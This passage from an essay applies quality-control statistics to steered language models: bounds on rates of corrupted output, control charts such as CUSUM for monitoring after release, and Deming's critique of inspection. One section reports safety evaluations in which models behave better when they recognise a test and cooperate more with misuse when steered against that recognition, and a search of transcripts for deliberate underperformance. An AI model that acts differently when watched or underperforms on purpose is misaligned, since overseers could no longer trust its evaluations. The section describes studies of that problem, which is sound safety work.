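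None of these three evaluation designs includes a count of corrupted outputs, so none gives an upper bound on their rate. The closest examples are the rules described earlier that exclude a setting when more than 5% or 20% of its outputs are degenerate. These cutoffs apply to the observed share. If 30 of 600 completions are degenerate, the setting passes a 5% rule, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 6.7%.

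### Steering in laboratories' safety evaluations

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Laboratories can study this by steering against the model's internal signs of that recognition and measuring whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this in its April 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It built three directions from matched prompts, such as prompts where an agent does or does not realise it is being tested, and subtracted them during automated audits. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse, but remained less common than in the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

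Anthropic used a strength of 0.1, where 1 corresponds to the average activation length in the model's middle layer. It describes this as roughly the highest strength that "kept degeneracy or other unusual outputs at negligible levels". So it checked for corruption and set the strength accordingly, but the account of the experiment gives no rate or bound for these outputs. "Negligible" could mean one transcript in 50 or one in 5,000.

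The difference affects how to read the result. A gibberish transcript contains no convincing deception, so corruption could make a steered model look safer than it is. It could also raise the score if the grader mistakes broken text for strange behaviour. Neither effect would matter if one transcript in 5,000 were corrupted, but at one in 50 they might matter when the change in the average score is small.

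Anthropic also steered with several control directions unrelated to alignment, built from pairs such as a train arriving and a train leaving. These help separate the effect of a direction's meaning from the effect of steering itself. They are a weaker control for corruption, because directions differ in how much damage they do at equal strength. In Pletenev's tests, a random direction ruined Qwen's text at a strength where the formality direction lowered perplexity.

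Anthropic states that the experiments, which were meant to study behaviour, used an early version of the model. A certificate based on them would not have covered the released version.

Later cards rely more on reading activations than on changing them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an investigator model that reviews transcripts using plain-language descriptions of the activations. The card also reports something close to a defect count. Anthropic sampled 500 transcripts from a version of the model without safeguards to search for deliberate underperformance, and found one that contained a malformed tool call and degenerated into gibberish. If the grader missed no others, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures is about 0.9% of transcripts. The review covered strange behaviour in general, without steering, but it shows that laboratories already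 collect the kind of data a certificate needs.

The move away from steering has drawn criticism for a different reason. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Steering is one way to estimate that effect, but laboratories that return to it will need to show that broken text did not distort the results.

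Steering has also been considered as a safeguard in a product. Willison (2026) quotes the original card for Claude Fable 5, which listed steering vectors among the methods Anthropic might use to make the model less effective at developing rival AI systems. Users would not have seen the intervention. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records a change to these safeguards two days after publication, so it is unclear whether steering was ever used on them this way. A certificate is more important when the intervention is invisible, because a user who receives a corrupted answer has no reason to suspect steering and report it.

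Anthropic's earlier research measured side effects with benchmarks. One study varied the steering strength of 29 features from −20 to 20 and found that MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5. In *Persona vectors*, steering against a bad trait after training removed the trait but made the model less intelligent. These results helped in choosing a method or a range, but they don't give a rate of broken outputs. All these examples come from one laboratory, and practice elsewhere may differ.

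### Monitoring after release

A certificate describes the model as it was when the inspector took the sample. Server faults, new software and new kinds of prompt can raise the defect rate later, so the developer needs to keep inspecting a small sample of outputs. Factories do this with control charts, which plot inspection results over time and flag those that would be unlikely at the normal defect rate.

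The usual chart for defects plots the share of defective items in each sample and raises an alarm above

p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the normal defect rate and n is the sample size. The formula relies on the normal distribution, which fits badly when a typical sample contains no defects. Suppose p is 0.01%. With 500 outputs a day the limit is 0.14%, so a single defective output (0.2%) triggers the alarm. That happens about one day in 20 even when nothing has changed, whereas the normal distribution would suggest about one day in 740. With 1,000 outputs a day, it takes two defective outputs to trigger the alarm. The lower limit is below zero in both cases, so the chart can never show that the model has improved.

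A better approach is to chart the number of outputs between one defect and the next. At a defect rate of 0.01%, the average gap is 10,000 outputs. If the rate rises to 0.1%, the average falls to 1,000, and short gaps become common. The inspector might raise an alarm whenever two defects occur within 500 outputs of each other. This rule uses the exact position of each defect, but it tests each gap without using the earlier ones.

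A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines them. It is a running total like the one described earlier for text in progress, but it scores whole outputs and never drops below zero. Its step sizes come from the same ratio of probabilities as the sequential test. To detect a rise in the defect rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, it adds 2,557 points for each defective output and subtracts 1 for each sound one. Suppose the alarm level is 5,000, the score starts at zero, and outputs 10,000, 10,600 and 11,500 are defective.

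| Output | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 2,557 |
| 10,600 | 1,958 | 4,515 |
| 11,500 | 3,616 | 6,173 (alarm) |

The other two charts would miss this cluster. Both gaps are longer than 500 outputs, and if the inspector divides the outputs into daily samples of 1,000, the three defects fall on three different days.

On average, the three charts compare as follows.

| Chart | Outputs between false alarms at 0.01% | Outputs needed to detect a rise to 0.1% |
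|---|---|---|
| Share defective, samples of 1,000 | 214,000 | 3,800 |
| Two defects within 500 outputs | 215,000 | 3,500 |
| CUSUM with alarm level 5,000 | 290,000 | 3,200 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms and still reacts fastest. Reynolds and Stoumbos found more generally that this kind of CUSUM detects a change substantially faster than the chart of sample proportions. They also showed that this CUSUM is equivalent to one based on the gaps between defects.

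The chart can also help to date a past fault. In *An introduction to the Bernoulli CUSUM*, Crowder applied one to old pass-or-fail records for an electronic component and found signs of a problem in earlier production. For a language model, knowing the date could help identify the software change that caused the corruption.

These figures assume that the developer knows the normal defect rate, but a zero-defect certificate gives only an upper bound on it. If the normal rate were 0.02%, the same CUSUM would raise an alarm about every 55,000 outputs even if the model had not changed. The developer should estimate the rate from the first weeks of monitoring and then set the chart. The chart should count only defects that a reader has confirmed, because a detector that wrongly flags one sound output in 1,000 would set off alarms constantly. Sampling only one output per session prevents a single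 bad conversation from looking like a general decline.

Sampling 1,000 outputs a day would take about three days to detect a tenfold rise in corruption. A product that writes a million answers a day could produce 3,000 corrupted answers in that time, so checks that need little compute, such as a character rule, should run on every output.

### Deming's objection

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, whose teaching influenced Japanese manufacturing, told managers to stop depending on inspection to achieve quality. A product's quality is already fixed by the time an inspector examines it. Inspection can separate good items from bad ones, but producing fewer bad ones requires changing the process.

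The objection is especially strong when a process is stable. Suppose each part a factory makes has an independent 0.5% chance of being defective. Chance alone then determines which batches give a clean sample, and the uninspected parts in accepted batches are just as likely to be defective as those in rejected ones. The factory pays for inspection and throws away batches without improving what its customers receive.

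Likewise, certifying a steered model does not repair it. A developer who keeps generating new directions until one passes is relying on inspection in the way Deming warned against. Lowering the steering strength or steering fewer components might do more good, since the studies described earlier found less damage with these changes.

A factory with a stable process learns little from another sample because it already knows its defect rate. But a developer deciding whether to release a new steering direction has to inspect its outputs to find out whether the rate is, say, zero or 5%. If each corrupted response costs the company 50 cents in complaints and support, a rate of at most 0.1% means a cost of at most $500 per million responses. The company can compare that figure with the benefit of answering in Hindi or the cost of using a prompt instead, which it couldn't do with a claim of "no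 loss of fluency". The developer can also use any defects found to decide which prompts and kinds of fault to work on when improving the process.

Deming's inspection rule for stable processes applies after release. A company should inspect every item if the defect rate exceeds the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a defective one through, and otherwise inspect none. If a judge model costs 0.05 cents per response and a corrupted response costs 50 cents, the break-even rate is 0.1%. The bound in the specimen is no higher than that, so the company could do without a judge on every response. A character rule costs almost nothing to run, so it would be worth keeping at a far lower defect rate.
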